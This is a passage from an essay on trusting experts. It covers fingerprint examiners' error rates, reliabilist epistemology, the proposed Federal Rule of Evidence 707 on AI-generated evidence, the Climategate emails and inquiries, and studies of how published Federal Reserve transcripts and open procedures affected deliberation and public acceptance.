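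The figures from Ulery and colleagues imply that examiners declared a match in about 61 per cent of comparisons of prints from the same finger. In the rest, they either ruled out the true source or called the comparison inconclusive. The total includes inconclusive answers because any comparison may end in one. Dividing 61 per cent by 0.147 per cent gives a likelihood ratio of about 415. A declared match therefore raises the odds from 1:1,000 to 415:1,000, a probability of 29 per cent.

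If police ran the same search 1,001,000 times, they would pick the right person about 1,000 times and the wrong one a million times. Examiners would declare about 610 true matches and 1,470 false ones, so most of the people they matched would be innocent.

The result changes with the error rate. The table applies the same assumption to both studies, that examiners recognise true matches 89 per cent of the time when inconclusive answers are left out.

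| False positive rate used | Rate | Probability that the suspect left the print |
|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues, inconclusive answers included | 1 in 681 | 29% |
| The same study, inconclusive answers left out | 1 in 605 | 35% |
| The same study, PCAST's upper limit | 1 in 306 | 21% |
| Pacheco and colleagues, inconclusive answers left out | 1 in 24 | 2% |

The treatment of inconclusive answers makes little difference, but the choice of study makes a very large one.

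In the test, 99.8 per cent of the declared matches were correct, because about six in ten of the comparisons involved prints from the same finger. If police already had good enough grounds to suspect someone that the odds were even, a match would also make it 99.8 per cent likely that he left the print. Mayfield was very unlikely to have left the print, judging by what the FBI knew before the comparison. It found him by searching a database of tens of millions of people, and had no evidence that he had recently been to Spain.

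A second examiner's opinion can make a match much more reliable. About 23 examiners saw each pair, so roughly 130 others looked at the six pairs that produced false matches, and none repeated the mistake. The true chance of repeating it could still be as high as about 2 per cent. Even at that rate, an independent second match would raise the probability that the match in the window example is correct from 29 to more than 90 per cent.

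### Knowledge without an explanation

Goldman, who listed track records among a novice's five sources of evidence, had earlier developed a theory of justification called process reliabilism. *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) argues that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The theory explains why people are justified in believing what they clearly see or remember, even if they can't describe how sight or memory works, but not what they guess or merely hope. On this view, an examiner can be justified in believing that two prints match without being able to say why.

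Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence that he has this power or that clairvoyance is possible. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Reliabilism seems to imply that his belief is justified, but BonJour thought it irrational, since from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch.

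Whether or not Norman's own belief is justified, nobody else would be warranted in trusting him until they had tested him. A juror is in the same position with a fingerprint examiner. The examiner's own belief might be justified simply because her method is reliable, but the juror needs evidence that it is. A black-box study can provide that evidence without anyone explaining how examiners recognise a match.

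### Which error rate applies

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out a well-known difficulty for reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Only a type of process has an error rate, because a single event happens just once, but every event belongs to many types. Someone who sees a maple through a window and believes it is a maple is using sight, identifying a tree by its leaves, and looking through glass on a sunny afternoon. These types may have different error rates, so reliabilism can't settle whether the belief is justified until someone chooses a type. If the type is as broad as "sight", a glimpse at dusk counts as being as reliable as a long look at noon. A type so narrow that it covers only this one event is either 100 per cent reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether the belief is true.

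The fingerprint results show how much the choice can matter. Four of the five latent prints behind the false matches came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with superglue fumes and light grey powder, which can make ridges look light where they should be dark. Only 18 per cent of the latent prints in the different-finger pairs came from this surface. If prints from treated metal made up a similar share of the comparisons, examiners declared false matches in 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of comparisons on that surface and no more than 0.06 per cent on others. In the window example, a match would then have about a 10 per cent chance of being right on treated metal and at least a 50 per cent chance on other surfaces. Six errors are far too few to make these figures dependable, but they suggest the overall rate may not describe either kind of print well.

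The examiner's circumstances may matter as well. In 2006 Dror and two colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match some years before. They told the examiners that the pair came from the Mayfield case, a well-known mistaken match. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original answer. The experiment was tiny, but only the story had changed, so examiners may have a different error rate when they have heard what the answer should be.

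The philosopher Mark Heller thinks context determines which type to use, much as it determines how tall someone has to be to count as tall. Another philosopher, James Beebe, argues for the broadest type that can't be divided further in a way that affects reliability. Beebe's proposal is a good guide for a court, because a judge following it would ask whether the surface, the database search or the examiner's knowledge of the case affects reliability. But each division leaves fewer test results for estimating the error rate. Ulery's team could not measure individual examiners' false positive rates with any precision, because each examiner had seen only about 33 pairs from different fingers.

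Courts face the same problem when someone applies a sound technique badly. DNA analysis is among the best-tested methods in forensic science, yet a Houston jury convicted Josiah Sutton of rape in 1999 after the police laboratory wrongly linked him to the evidence. A new test excluded him four years later. Studies of DNA analysis in good laboratories could not have revealed this error. PCAST distinguished a method's validity in principle from its validity as applied, which requires evidence that the examiner can use the method well and did so in the case at hand. Rule 702 makes a similar distinction, and the justices in *Kumho Tire* relied on it when they asked about one tyre rather than tyre inspection in general.

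### Machines that give expert opinions

Judges apply Rule 702 to an expert who relies on an AI system, but it is less clear what they should do when a witness who isn't an expert presents an AI system's output. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who presents the result of a facial recognition search but merely "pressed the button". A lawyer can't cross-examine the software that produced the result, only the witness who ran it.

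In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the committee recommended publishing Rule 707 for comment. The rule would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same opinion from a human witness. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the rule would have covered an AI system's report that a doctor had missed a diagnosis, for example, but not a thermometer reading.

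Many commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried that it would make courts apply the stricter test to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that poorer litigants could not afford the experts they would need. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union replied that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts.

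In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Under the committee's draft note, judges should usually find that a system whose results nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering it can overcome this if an expert describes how developers trained it and studies show a low error rate. The case for admitting fingerprint examiners is similar, since they can't fully explain their judgements either but have taken tests with known answers. The note would also have judges ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances like those of the case,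 and whether its training data represented the relevant population. A facial recognition system might do well on passport photographs and badly on dark footage from a car park, so a party could not use the passport results to support a match from the footage.

The committee held off on sending the revised draft out for comment so that it could consult specialists first. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was at least three years from taking effect. The specialists who spoke to the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

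## The leaked emails of climate scientists

Climate scientists can't take a test like the fingerprint examiners', so people who doubt them may want to see how they work. They got the chance in November 2009, when an unidentified hacker copied emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and posted them online, a few weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen. Satter (2010) reports in *'Climategate' inquiry mostly vindicates scientists* that the emails numbered more than 1,000 and went back 13 years.

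The unit, which Phil Jones directed, compiles one of the main records of global temperature. Several of its members had also helped write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research for governments.

### How two of the messages read

*Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) quotes a 1999 email in which Jones told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" on some temperature series, in one case "to hide the decline". To many outsiders this sounded like a confession that scientists had covered up a cooling world. Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president in 2008, wrote in the *Washington Post* that scientists had manipulated data to hide a decline in global temperatures. But Jones had no such decline to hide, because 1998 had been the hottest year since thermometer records began.

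The decline was in the density of wood in tree rings. Trees in cold places tend to grow denser wood in warm summers, so researchers use old wood to estimate temperatures from before thermometers. Jones's colleague Keith Briffa had found that the density of wood in many northern trees followed the temperature well until about 1960, then fell even though thermometers showed warming. He had reported this discrepancy in the journal *Nature* the year before Jones's email. "Mike" was the American climatologist Michael Mann, who had plotted thermometer readings alongside his own estimates of past temperatures in the same journal. Scientists often call a neat solution to a problem a "trick".

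Jones was drawing a graph of the past thousand years for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. He cut off Briffa's series at about 1960, filled in the later years with thermometer readings, and smoothed the result into one line. Specialists would have understood that he left out the later tree-ring figures because they plainly didn't match the actual temperature. Palin was wrong about what Jones had hidden, but Jones had hidden something a careful reader would want to know. Readers of the report couldn't see where the line changed from tree rings to thermometers, or that the tree rings had stopped tracking temperature. That failure matters because if tree rings didn't reflect the recent warming, they might not reflect a warm period in the Middle Ages either.

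In another message, from 2004, Jones told Mann about two papers he considered worthless. In one of them, the economist Ross McKitrick and the climatologist Patrick Michaels argued that economic development near weather stations had distorted the temperature record. Jones wrote that he and a colleague would keep both papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!"

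Jones said in this message that he wanted to exclude the two papers, and he was a lead author of the relevant chapter. An outsider could easily conclude that climate scientists were silencing their critics. People in the field knew that two authors couldn't redefine peer review and that many other authors and reviewers would work on the report, and the version that the IPCC published in 2007 discussed both papers. Knowing the field doesn't make the message look much better, but while the message is good evidence of Jones's attitude, the published report is better evidence of what the IPCC's formal procedure let him do.

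### What the inquiries found

A House of Commons committee, a panel of scientists under Lord Oxburgh and a team under Sir Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, each investigated the affair in Britain. Moore counts eight investigations in all. According to the University of East Anglia's *About the review*, Russell's team examined how the unit collected and shared data, how it submitted its work to peer review, and whether it had complied with freedom of information law.

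In July 2010 Russell announced that the scientists' rigour and honesty were "not in doubt", the Associated Press (2010) reported. His team found no evidence of behaviour that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions, according to The Independent's *'Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest'*. The team also tested the charge that the unit had tampered with temperature data. In less than two days, it downloaded weather-station records from public sources, wrote its own computer program and found much the same warming as the unit had.

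The team did call the 1999 graph misleading. It thought Jones should have told readers that he had cut off a series and joined it to another, though it saw nothing wrong in principle with doing either. Russell also criticised "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". Jones had once asked a man who wanted the unit's data why he should share it, when "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". Longino and Oreskes think critics are supposed to find something wrong, and Anderson counts hiding data against a scientist.

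The unit had some excuse, because in July 2009 it received about 60 requests for information within a few days, many from readers of a sceptical blog. Other organisations held most of the raw temperature data, so the unit could not have kept it secret. But it should have published a list of the weather stations it used, and Russell's team found its answers to reasonable requests unhelpful and defensive. The BBC (2010) quoted the team as writing that the university must not treat information laws as "impositions".

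Watson describes the emails as showing "normal and respectable" science. That is fair to much of the correspondence, but too generous about the graph and the refusals to share data.

Some critics did not trust the inquiries either. Montford's *Climategate Inquiries*, published by a group that campaigns against mainstream climate policy, objects that they were hurried and not independent enough. The university had set up two of the three, and the Royal Society had let the unit suggest papers for Oxburgh's panel to read. The complaint about the panel is reasonable, since scientists under investigation should not help choose the evidence. But it does not affect the temperature check, which anyone with the skills could repeat.

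Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had publicly condemned the 1999 graph, led a much larger check, partly funded by a foundation linked to Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who had funded opponents of climate policy. Muller's team gathered records from more than 30,000 weather stations and reported in 2011 that the land had warmed by about 1°C since the 1950s, in line with earlier records. In Goldman's terms, Muller's agreement was strong evidence because he would have been quite willing to announce the opposite. But he had checked thermometer records, not tree rings, so his result did not show how warm the Middle Ages were.

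### The effect on public trust

In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared their surveys of American adults from 2008 and from a few weeks after the leak. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell from about 83 to 74 per cent. Roughly half of those who had followed the story said it had lowered their trust. Most of this loss was among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views, and scientists remained the most trusted source overall.

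It is hard to say how much of the fall the emails caused. The economy had collapsed between the two surveys, which may have made people less worried about the climate. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone who had never trusted climate scientists could blame the emails. In a 2014 study, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith looked at internet searches instead. They found that searches for sceptical terms rose sharply after the leak, but they found no effect that lasted more than a few months.

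These studies measured how much people trusted scientists, but not whether they had good grounds to. People who stopped trusting the thermometer record because of the "trick" had misunderstood it, though becoming warier of unexplained graphs was a reasonable lesson. *Climategate report* (Orlowski, 2010) highlighted Russell's call for a campaign "to win hearts and minds". Such a campaign might have increased trust, but a list of weather stations would have given people better grounds for it.

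### Front stage and back stage

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens offers one explanation of why the emails were so unsettling. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), he describes how people rely on "expert systems", the technical and professional knowledge that organises much of daily life. Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on architects and builders she has never met. Like Luhmann, Giddens thinks she trusts a system more than any person in it.

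She does meet some of the system's representatives, at what Giddens calls access points. An airline passenger can't inspect the engines, but the calm manner of the cabin crew reassures him. Giddens draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre in which people perform for an audience on the front stage and prepare or relax on the back stage. Professionals keep the two apart partly because their work needs concentration, and partly because they know that patients would trust hospitals less if they saw every mistake doctors made.

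This account mainly explains why people feel trust rather than when trust is warranted, since a passenger learns very little about the engines from seeing a calm crew. But it fits the emails well, because the public had seen climate scientists mostly through finished papers and official reports, and was now reading their private messages to one another.

Sociologists who had spent time with scientists were less surprised by the emails. In the 1970s Harry Collins interviewed physicists who disagreed about Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. Others had built detectors and found nothing, but this counted against Weber only if their detectors worked. The obvious way to show that a detector worked was to detect a wave, and physicists had not agreed that there were any to detect. So they relied on other considerations, such as a rival's honesty and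 reputation. Collins later summed up the lesson as "distance lends enchantment", meaning that science looks more certain to people further from it.

In *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay described a similar contrast among biochemists. The biochemists wrote their papers as if the facts had led them to their conclusions, but in interviews they often attributed their rivals' conclusions to stubbornness, ambition or personal dislike. Jones's remark that a paper was "just garbage" would not have stood out in those interviews.

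If scientists in sound fields insult their rivals in private as often as scientists in unsound ones, a rude email is no evidence of whether a field is sound. Withholding data is some evidence that a field is unsound, because people with something to hide have more reason to do it. A reader with no research experience would probably find both equally shocking.

### Why openness might make experts worse

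O'Neill argued against too much openness in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, warning that people who expect the public to read everything they write "may massage the truth". Head teachers and employers, for example, write bland, uninformative references. If Jones had expected strangers to read his emails, he would presumably have been more polite about the two papers, and nobody would have learned that he wanted to exclude them.

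O'Neill worried that experts would invent reasons for the public and otherwise carry on as before. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that they may also decide differently. His clearest example is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities for donors. For much of its existence it relied mainly on overhead, the money a charity spends on its own staff and administration. Low overhead looks good to donors with little time, but charities that competed for better ratings cut overhead so far that they had too few staff to work effectively.

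Suppose a charity that gives out mosquito nets wants to hire someone to check whether families use them. If nobody examines its accounts closely, the managers might hire her and record her salary as aid. Nguyen calls this deception, the effect that O'Neill described. Under stricter auditing, they might hire her only if they could still keep overhead low, which he calls limitation. In time, they might see low overhead as the goal and never think of hiring her. Nguyen calls this guidance and considers it the most damaging, because the managers have stopped using their own knowledge of what makes a charity effective.

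The pressure also does harm when experts can't put their reasons into words. An experienced paediatrician may see at a glance, from a baby's skin, movements and way of looking at people, that it is seriously ill. If she could act only on reasons an outsider would accept, Nguyen argues, she would have to follow simple rules, as a beginner does.

The fingerprint tests suggest a way round this, since researchers can check an expert's results without asking for her reasons. Nguyen agrees that such checks work where outsiders can recognise success, as when a bridge stays up. But outsiders need some of the relevant expertise to judge whether a charity has done much good or a theatre company deserves a grant. If they choose the measure themselves, they may choose a poor one, such as the charity's overhead.

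Nguyen also thinks that some reasons are fully intelligible only within a community. He describes a university programme for LGBTQ+ students that wanted to set up spaces only for those students. Administrators understood the request but gave more weight to the worry that it would be discriminatory. In Nguyen's view, they did not appreciate the strength of reasons that were obvious to people who had lived with harassment. His example shows that outsiders can undervalue such a reason, though it leaves open whether insiders give it the right weight. The administrators' worry was also a reason to consider.

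### Stephen John's case against openness

In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Stephen John used the leaked emails to argue that openness can mislead people. As Moore explains it, John thinks that laypeople who accept a scientific claim in effect assume both that they should believe whatever meets scientific standards and that scientific institutions work well enough for the claims scientists announce to meet those standards. Climate sceptics usually accept the first assumption and doubt the second.

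People judge whether the institutions are working by comparing them with their own idea of how science should look. John calls this idea a folk philosophy of science and thinks it is often wrong. For example, people may believe that scientists should always encourage debate, although a field can sometimes make more progress if its members are stubborn. Someone who believes this may look inside a healthy field and decide that it is corrupt.

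John concludes that scientists have no general duty to be open and may "well-lead" the public, which means guiding people to true beliefs by leaving out complications or sounding more certain than they are. Moore compares this to the doctors in a 1961 survey, 90 per cent of whom said they would not tell patients they had cancer.

The 1999 graph is a good test of this advice, whatever Jones intended by it. He left out a complication that might have confused readers and showed them a line he believed to be right. When the email came out ten years later, the omission looked like fraud and did far more harm than a footnote would have. John accepts that well-leading can backfire if people find out. Moore adds that it can work only on people who already trust scientists.

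### Who should see what

Moore replies that laypeople rarely have to interpret expert work alone. They rely on "trust proxies", such as politicians, journalists and campaign groups, who study the matter more closely than most people have time to. AIDS activists became such proxies when they learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. Moore thinks such challenges can improve the science, even if the critics misunderstand it at first.

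Many readers relied on the journalist George Monbiot, who accepts the mainstream view of climate change, as a proxy. He called for Jones to resign soon after the leak. After the inquiries, Monbiot (2010) wrote in *Filth and Fury* that Jones should stay, "but only just", and still criticised his secrecy. A reader who had seen him condemn Jones had some reason to take his change of mind seriously. A sceptic would probably have read Montford instead, and Moore concedes that people who rely on proxies must still decide which ones to trust. Moore also thinks distrust can be useful, because it leads people to investigate experts and create safeguards that make them behave better.

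Nguyen would still like outsiders to inspect experts' decisions occasionally, without monitoring them constantly. Philosophy departments, for example, used to appoint people largely on an intuitive sense of who was good at philosophy. This favoured white men, and simple counts helped to expose the bias.

He also distinguishes disclosure aimed at the public from disclosure aimed at other experts. Experts are less likely to misunderstand what they see, so the people they are checking have less need to simplify. Most of Russell's criticisms concerned information that specialists could have used. Scientists can publish a list of weather stations without simplifying their reasoning for non-experts or releasing their private emails.

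It isn't always clear who counts as an expert, though. Steve McIntyre, a retired Canadian mining consultant who had repeatedly asked the unit for data, held no academic post, but in 2007 he had found a mistake in NASA's temperature figures for the United States, which NASA corrected. If scientists had shared data only with colleagues, they would have shut out a critic who could find real errors. But Nguyen notes that political opponents have used open data to harass climate scientists. Even if experts do all the checking, the public still has to trust them not to protect one another.

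Several papers from 2025 examine what openness should involve. Giubilini and his co-authors want experts to admit uncertainty, disagreement and the value judgements behind their advice. Watson doubts that this would win much trust, and cites the reaction to the emails. He concedes that nobody who recommends openness has stolen emails in mind. He would rather people relied on experts they already know in neighbouring fields, who can help them decide how far to trust a specialist.

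In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen distinguishes releasing information from explaining it to an audience and from answering that audience's criticism. The hacker only released the emails, leaving readers to work out what "the decline" was. Explanation would have helped, but it takes time and the public may not pay attention. Answering criticism is also risky, because powerful groups can use the process to intimidate scientists. Metzen notes that John treats the affair as a warning about openness, while another researcher, Silke Beck, blames a lack of openness. Both can be right, since the unit's refusals made critics suspicious and the leak then gave them phrases to quote.

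Almassi (2025) argues in *Glass Hospitals* that experts should interpret their work for particular audiences instead of simply exposing it. To judge whether they have done so honestly, he recommends Annette Baier's test of whether experts are relying on people's ignorance of something to keep their trust. A health official fails this test if she is relieved that nobody asks an awkward question, even if she would have answered it truthfully. Almassi is sympathetic to John's doubts about openness, but well-leading also seems to fail the test, because it stops working once people know about it.

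O'Neill argued in her lectures that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, but she never proposed secrecy as a remedy. She said that people need information they can check. In later work that Metzen discusses, she says that communication must be accessible, so that its audience can follow it, and assessable, so that they can tell, for instance, whether a claim rests on evidence or speculation. In 2012 she served on a Royal Society working group that asked scientists to publish data in a form other people could understand, assess and reuse. The group's chairman, Geoffrey Boulton, had been on Russell's team.

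The 1999 graph could have met this standard with a short caption saying that one line used tree rings until 1960 and thermometers afterwards, because the tree rings had stopped following the temperature. Few readers could have judged whether this was a good reason to cut off the tree-ring series, but they would have known what to ask an expert.

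## Opening committee meetings: the Federal Reserve and the Swedish experiments

A caption on the 1999 graph would have explained a decision, whereas the leaked emails exposed private discussions. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguished these two kinds of openness in a 2009 article on political representation. Officials offer transparency in rationale when they publish the facts and reasons behind a decision, and transparency in process when they let outsiders see the deliberation. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese drew a similar distinction that year between "reasoned" and "fishbowl" transparency.

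*Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) uses the Swedish parliament as an example. Parties usually settle the votes in private, then defend their positions in open debate. Someone in the public gallery hears the reasons for a bill, but not what one party gave another to get it passed.

Mansbridge thinks officials should often publish their reasons instead of being fully open. Whether she is right depends partly on how committee members behave when they know outsiders will read what they say, and partly on how the public responds.

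### A committee that thought its tapes were gone

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main American interest rate. Seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks all join its discussions, but only 12 of the 19 can vote at any one time.

From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first they typed out nearly every word and put a copy in the archives. Most members learned about these transcripts in October 1993, when Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, was pressing the chairman, Alan Greenspan, to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

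Greenspan had warned Congress against publication. He said members needed to test half-formed ideas on one another, and that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". O'Neill and Nguyen also expected experts to behave differently when outsiders were watching, and defenders of jury secrecy make a similar prediction. The prediction is hard to test because there is rarely a record of what people said when they thought nobody would read it, but the Fed had almost two decades of such records.

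Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used the transcripts to compare meetings before and after the discovery. They expected publication to have two effects. A member who wants outsiders to think well of her has more reason to study the economy before a meeting if they will read what she says there, an effect economists call discipline. But she also has more reason to agree with her colleagues, because a mistake looks worse if no one else made it.

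Both effects should be stronger for newcomers, because outsiders have already formed a view of someone who has spent 20 years at the Fed. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that young presidents with careers to make and families to feed opposed the governors less forcefully.

### Measuring what members said

Each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members took turns describing the economy, usually from statements they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Hansen and his co-authors expected better preparation to show mainly in the first discussion and conformity mainly in the second.

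They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. To measure content, they used a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Nobody specifies these groups in advance, but most of the 40 it found were easy to recognise as topics, such as inflation or trade. The program then estimated how much of each member's contribution was about each topic.

Many topics had little to do with members' views on interest rates. To find the relevant ones, they used data from the economist Ellen Meade, who had read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. They kept the topics that best predicted disagreement and used them to measure how closely a member's topics matched the committee's average, and to estimate how likely she was to go along with Greenspan.

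After the discovery, the average member used 30 per cent more words in the policy discussion but made 16 per cent fewer statements. Members also asked 29 per cent fewer questions and cited 45 per cent more numbers. We would expect these changes if members had stopped arguing and begun to read out speeches. But the changes may have other causes. Fed staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed some short interruptions, and the economy had also changed.

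Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings, because an edited transcript or a recession should affect both groups, while worries about reputation should affect newcomers more. They followed the 19 people who were members in October 1993 for up to four years before and after that month. The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

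| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's average topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers used more figures and raised topics that their colleagues had not. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often and kept closer to their colleagues' topics, though only one of three measures of similarity showed a clear change.

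### Whether newcomers really prepared more

As a check, Hansen and his colleagues repeated the comparison with a false date, October 1990, when nothing relevant happened. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 47.5 per cent after the false date, almost exactly as much as after the real one. They attributed this to noise because it was not statistically significant, but it makes the rise after 1993 weak evidence of better preparation. The time newcomers spent on topics about data is better evidence, because it rose by 24 per cent after the real date and if anything fell after the false one. The numbers they cited in the policy discussion are also better evidence, for the same reason.

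A newcomer might also quote figures just to look well prepared, in which case other members would have little reason to take up her points. Hansen and colleagues therefore measured influence, using a method like the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member scores highly if others later talk about the topics she raised, and higher still if those members are themselves influential.

Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent relative to veterans, depending on how similarity was measured. Hansen and his co-authors conclude that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. But a newcomer who echoed the committee might also score well on this measure, because committees tend to return to the same topics.

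A second version of the measure is less open to this objection. It compares what a member said in the economic discussion, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues, with what others said later the same day. Newcomers' influence over the committee also rose on this version, by 2 to 7 per cent, but their influence on Greenspan clearly rose on only one of three measures. The evidence for better preparation is therefore reasonable but not strong. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

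### The evidence on dissent

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had already used the same event to study disagreement. Because members almost always voted with Greenspan, Meade and Stasavage looked at what members said before the vote. They found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with his proposal once they knew the Fed would publish the transcripts.

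This comparison was of the committee before and after the change, so something else, such as a calmer economy, may have made members agree more. Comparing newcomers with veterans avoids that problem, but the results on dissent are less firm than the table suggests. Hansen and colleagues estimated the probability of dissent from the topics a member talked about. When they used Meade's original record of who disagreed, newcomers again seemed to dissent less than veterans after 1993, but the difference could have been due to chance. Their topic-based estimate also shows no clear fall in dissent across the whole committee.

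Publication probably made some junior members more cautious, though nobody can say by how much. If a new member would have supported Greenspan's proposal whether or not she thought it wise, then in Goldman's terms her support in the transcript gives an outsider no further evidence that the proposal was wise. Support recorded in transcripts from before the discovery is better evidence, because members had no public audience to please.

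### Discussion that moves elsewhere

Members can also keep discussions unpublished by having them outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer such conversations. When Hansen and his co-authors left the other governors out of the analysis, their main results became stronger, so private talks in Washington probably don't explain those results. But the transcripts alone don't show how far Greenspan had already won the governors over.

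De Fine Licht and Naurin give examples from Europe. After television cameras entered meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers, Margot Wallström, a European commissioner, joked that "we are gaining weight", because ministers now held much longer private lunches before the meetings. Swedes have had a constitutional right to see official documents since the 18th century. One critic called it "the right to examine empty cabinets", because officials had learned not to write things down. A commission set up to investigate Sweden's secret cooperation with NATO during the Cold War had to find some of the most important documents in London.

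Officials could plan for publication in all these cases. De Fine Licht and Naurin contrast this with information that reaches the public through a third party, such as a reporter or a whistle-blower. The hacked climate emails and the Army economist's complaint about the Mississippi locks became public this way. Such information is better evidence of how officials normally behave, but leaks are too rare and selective for outsiders to rely on as a regular check.

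The Bank of England has tried a compromise. Its rate-setting committee used to meet over two days, with open-ended debate on the first and prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues like this arrangement because members have a reason to prepare a good argument but can still change their minds in private. In Mansbridge's terms it is closer to transparency in rationale, since the public can read each member's reasons but can't see whether anyone raised a serious objection the day before.

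### What makes people accept a decision

Politicians often hope that openness will win them public support. The European Union, for example, promised more openness after Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler gives one reason to expect this to work. In the 1980s he interviewed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and the courts. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people were more willing to accept a decision, even one that went against them, if they thought the authorities had reached it fairly. They cared whether officials were impartial, treated them with respect and let them have their say.

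Openness could therefore help by showing people that a procedure is fair, and people may also think an open procedure is fairer in itself. But it could do harm if what they see is unpleasant.

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, tested this with short fictional stories about representatives who adopted new rules of conduct for a school. The researchers varied how much participants learned about the decision, then asked how willing they were to accept the way it was made. Participants were more accepting if they read the reasons, even if the representatives had met in private and explained themselves only afterwards. Showing the deliberation raised acceptance above this level only if the representatives argued respectfully and rationally, close to the ideal of democratic theorists. Many real meetings would fall short of that ideal, as the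 climate scientists' emails did.

De Fine Licht then asked whether the subject of the decision mattered. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes her experiment, in which 1,032 people read about one of two types of local decision. In one, politicians closed a library to fund a non-profit organisation. In the other, they funded pedestrian crossings rather than traffic barriers, a choice that could affect who got hurt. Some participants learned nothing about how the politicians had decided, some read the politicians' reasons afterwards, and others read about a process that was open to the public throughout. They then rated how fair the decision was and said whether they would accept it or protest.

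With full openness, people tended to accept the library closure even if they disagreed with it. But they were less inclined to protest against the road safety decision if they had only read the reasons afterwards. De Fine Licht attributes this to people finding it offensive to watch someone weigh lives against money. A council with a limited budget still has to make such choices, and one that makes them carefully may look worse in public than one that pretends it doesn't have to.

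### Dutch inspectors and secret trade talks

A larger Dutch experiment partly supports these findings. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, surveyed 1,546 adults about the national regulators of schools, health care and financial markets. Each participant read about one regulator, and a control group saw only a general description of it. The rest read that it had caught an organisation breaking the rules and given it a second chance, but had later punished it. Some also read how the regulator had decided on the punishment, for example by holding hearings. Others read that it had done so to protect vulnerable pupils, patients or customers, and a final group read both explanations.

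All participants then rated the regulator's competence, concern for the public and honesty. Those who had read about the case trusted the regulator more than the control group did, but the effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in trust. The increase was clear for the schools and health regulators but not for the financial one.

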